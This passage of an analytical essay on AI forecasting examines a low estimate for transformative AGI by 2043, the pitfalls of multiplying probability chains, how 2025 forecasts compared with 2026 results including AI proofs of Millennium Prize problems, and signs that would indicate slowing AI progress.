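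Their low estimate also depends on a demanding definition of transformative AGI, which must do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. AI could take over most scientific research by 2030 and still fail this test in 2043 because there weren't enough robots. The remaining 99.6% is therefore not the probability of a slow future, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves expected "stunning advancements" over the next 20 years.

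Two of their estimates bear more directly on ethical concern and cost. They give regulation a 30% chance of delaying AGI past 2043, because they expect fear for jobs, social unrest and security worries to make governments act once AGI is near. They give a severe depression a 5% chance of causing the same delay. Together, these estimates imply about a 34% chance that at least one of the two delays AGI past 2043, assuming everything technical goes well. These are two people's guesses from 2023, and the depression estimate doesn't cover a crash confined to AI companies, but they are more specific than anything in the panel's published summaries.

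### How a long chain can mislead

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer. If all ten steps had a 90% chance, the product would be 35%. For the product to reach 50%, each step would need a chance of about 93%. People rarely feel that confident about anything 20 years away, so they choose cautious figures, and the effect of that caution grows with each multiplication.

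Multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps is valid only if each estimate assumes the earlier steps succeeded, which is hard to do. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that ten steps each have a 90% chance or that they each have a 50% chance. Averaging gives 70% a step and a product of 2.8%. The correct answer is about 17%, the average of the two possible products (35% and 0.1%). Each success is evidence that the higher odds apply, so the estimates for later steps should rise towards 90%.

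Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they adjusted for this. For example, they assume that a world close to AGI builds chip factories much faster than today's world does. They also assume a higher risk of regulation and war in such a world, which has the opposite effect. It is hard to tell from outside whether they adjusted enough, and I expect most readers' answers to depend on how much they think AI would help with robots and chips.

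A chain of probabilities can also count the same obstacle twice. In the forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a reader asks what the 60% chance in the opening step covers. It seems to include the many ways that complicated projects go wrong in practice, but later steps lower the probability again for algorithms that take too long to train or cost too much to run.

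Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can also make a slow future look misleadingly unlikely. A ban on larger training runs might require strong public support, a law, a president who signs it, courts that uphold it, rivals who agree and companies that obey. If each of these six steps had a 60% chance, the ban would have about a 5% chance. That would be a poor estimate of the chance of a slow future, because AI could also slow without a ban, after a market crash or a technical failure.

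### How the forecasts have fared

Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He is a LEAP panelist and includes his own mistakes.

| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 75% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by 2030 | LEAP's median expert, 2025 | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved problem of Millennium Prize standard around 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | September 2026 |
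| OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress | Anthropic was earning about $65 billion |
| AI assists with 4% of work by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 5.7% |
| No large effect on GDP or employment yet | Most forecasters | Correct |

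Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. *AI 2027* also overestimated the overall pace, with real progress at about 70 to 90% of the predicted speed, but it underestimated revenue.

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a pace between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Second, he misjudged how test scores grow. These scores follow a curve on which a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so early results look less impressive than they are.

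This record counts against people who expected technical limits to slow AI in 2025 or 2026, but it should be discounted somewhat for two reasons. First, a forecast for 2030 can be shown to be too slow as early as 2026, but not too fast until 2030 has passed, so early scoring mostly catches forecasts that were too slow. Second, the errors share a cause. If the faster trend of 2024 explains nearly all of them, they are closer to one big surprise than to five separate ones.

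The forecasting record offers little evidence on whether objections and cost slow AI development, because most of the local moratoriums date from 2026 and the sharp falls in AI shares came in November, after Todd had published. The forecast that held up best, on GDP and employment, was about AI's effect on the economy, which depends heavily on adoption. Over the past two years, forecasts that capable AI would spread slowly have been much more accurate than forecasts that AI would stop improving.

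### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

In 2025 the LEAP panel also forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems. The median expert gave a 60% chance. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, on the equations that describe how fluids flow. About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million (Daily Baltic, *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed*, 2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. *An Anthropic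 mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. The prizes remain unclaimed, but the panel's question didn't require anyone to claim one.

The median expert, at 60%, correctly considered the outcome more likely than not, but it came surprisingly early. Spread evenly over the years from mid-2025 to 2040, a 60% chance amounts to nearly 6% a year, or about 8% by November 2026. Most experts would presumably have put more of the chance in later years, which would make the November 2026 figure even lower. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027, more than a year later.

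Forecasts made shortly before a breakthrough did no better. On 12 August, Howlett's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* correctly reported in Scientific American that Claude had made progress on a related problem but had not proved the Riemann hypothesis, which was proved three months later. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks that only a week earlier, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

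GO-Science's Slow Burn scenario, published in June 2026, describes AI in 2030 that writes nearly all code but is still weak at open-ended work and original insight. In mathematics, that limit lasted about five months. A defender of the scenario could point out that Alpöge guided the approach, at least early on, and that a computer can check a proof. No comparable check exists for a business strategy or a theory in history, and Slow Burn's AI might still be weak at those. I find this defence about half convincing. The proof doesn't show that AI has good judgement in general, but scenario writers can no longer assume that AI has no original insight.

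The causes of the slowdown in Slow Burn remain more plausible than its description of AI. A shortage of compute, a market correction or public opposition could still occur in 2028, and the proof of a theorem does not prevent them. AI would be much more capable when progress slowed than the scenario describes.

### Signs to watch

The thresholds below are rough judgements, based where possible on existing trends and forecasts. Seven months is METR's doubling time for 2019 to 2025, 20% is close to the average yearly growth in spending that Gartner's figures imply up to 2030, and 30% is the share of 2028 capacity that UBS thought construction pauses could put at risk.

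| Sign | Raises the odds of a slow future | Lowers them | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Doubling takes over 7 months for a full year | Doubling stays under 4 months through 2027 | METR |
| Spending on AI data centres | Grows by less than 20% in 2027 | Grows by more than 50% | Gartner and companies' quarterly accounts |
| Frontier developers' revenue | Grows by less than half in a year | At least doubles | Epoch AI |
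| US data centres late because of objections | 30% or more of capacity due in 2028 | Under 10% | SemiAnalysis's checks of individual projects |
| American law | Congress caps training or bans AI from improving itself | Congress overrides local moratoriums | Official texts of the laws |
| US–China agreement | Inspectors visit data centres by 2030 | No agreed method of verification by 2029 | Joint statements |
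| Use at work | AI assists with under 9% of US work hours in 2030 | Over 18% before 2030 | Repeated national surveys of workers |

The median expert on the 2025 panel expected AI use at work to be 18% in 2030, with a one-in-four chance that it would be below 9%. This indicator measures adoption, and it could point to a slow future even if the time horizon points to a fast one.

Reading the signs together helps identify the cause. If time horizons stall while spending and construction continue, the most likely cause is a technical limit. If spending falls first and time horizons slow a year or so later, cost is the better explanation, and this pattern would also fit the model of Whitfill and colleagues. METR's public figures could mislead if governments began to hold back releases, because a company might keep improving a model that outsiders could not test.

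A government restriction on the release of an AI system is quite likely. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict a system's initial release on safety grounds by 2028, rising to 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released both models. A ban on one release would be weak evidence of a slow future if it lasted a few weeks, and much stronger evidence if it lasted six months or extended to training.

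A serious accident could change several of these signs at once. The same experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. If one happens, they think it has even odds of coming by 2035, which implies roughly a 31% chance by then.
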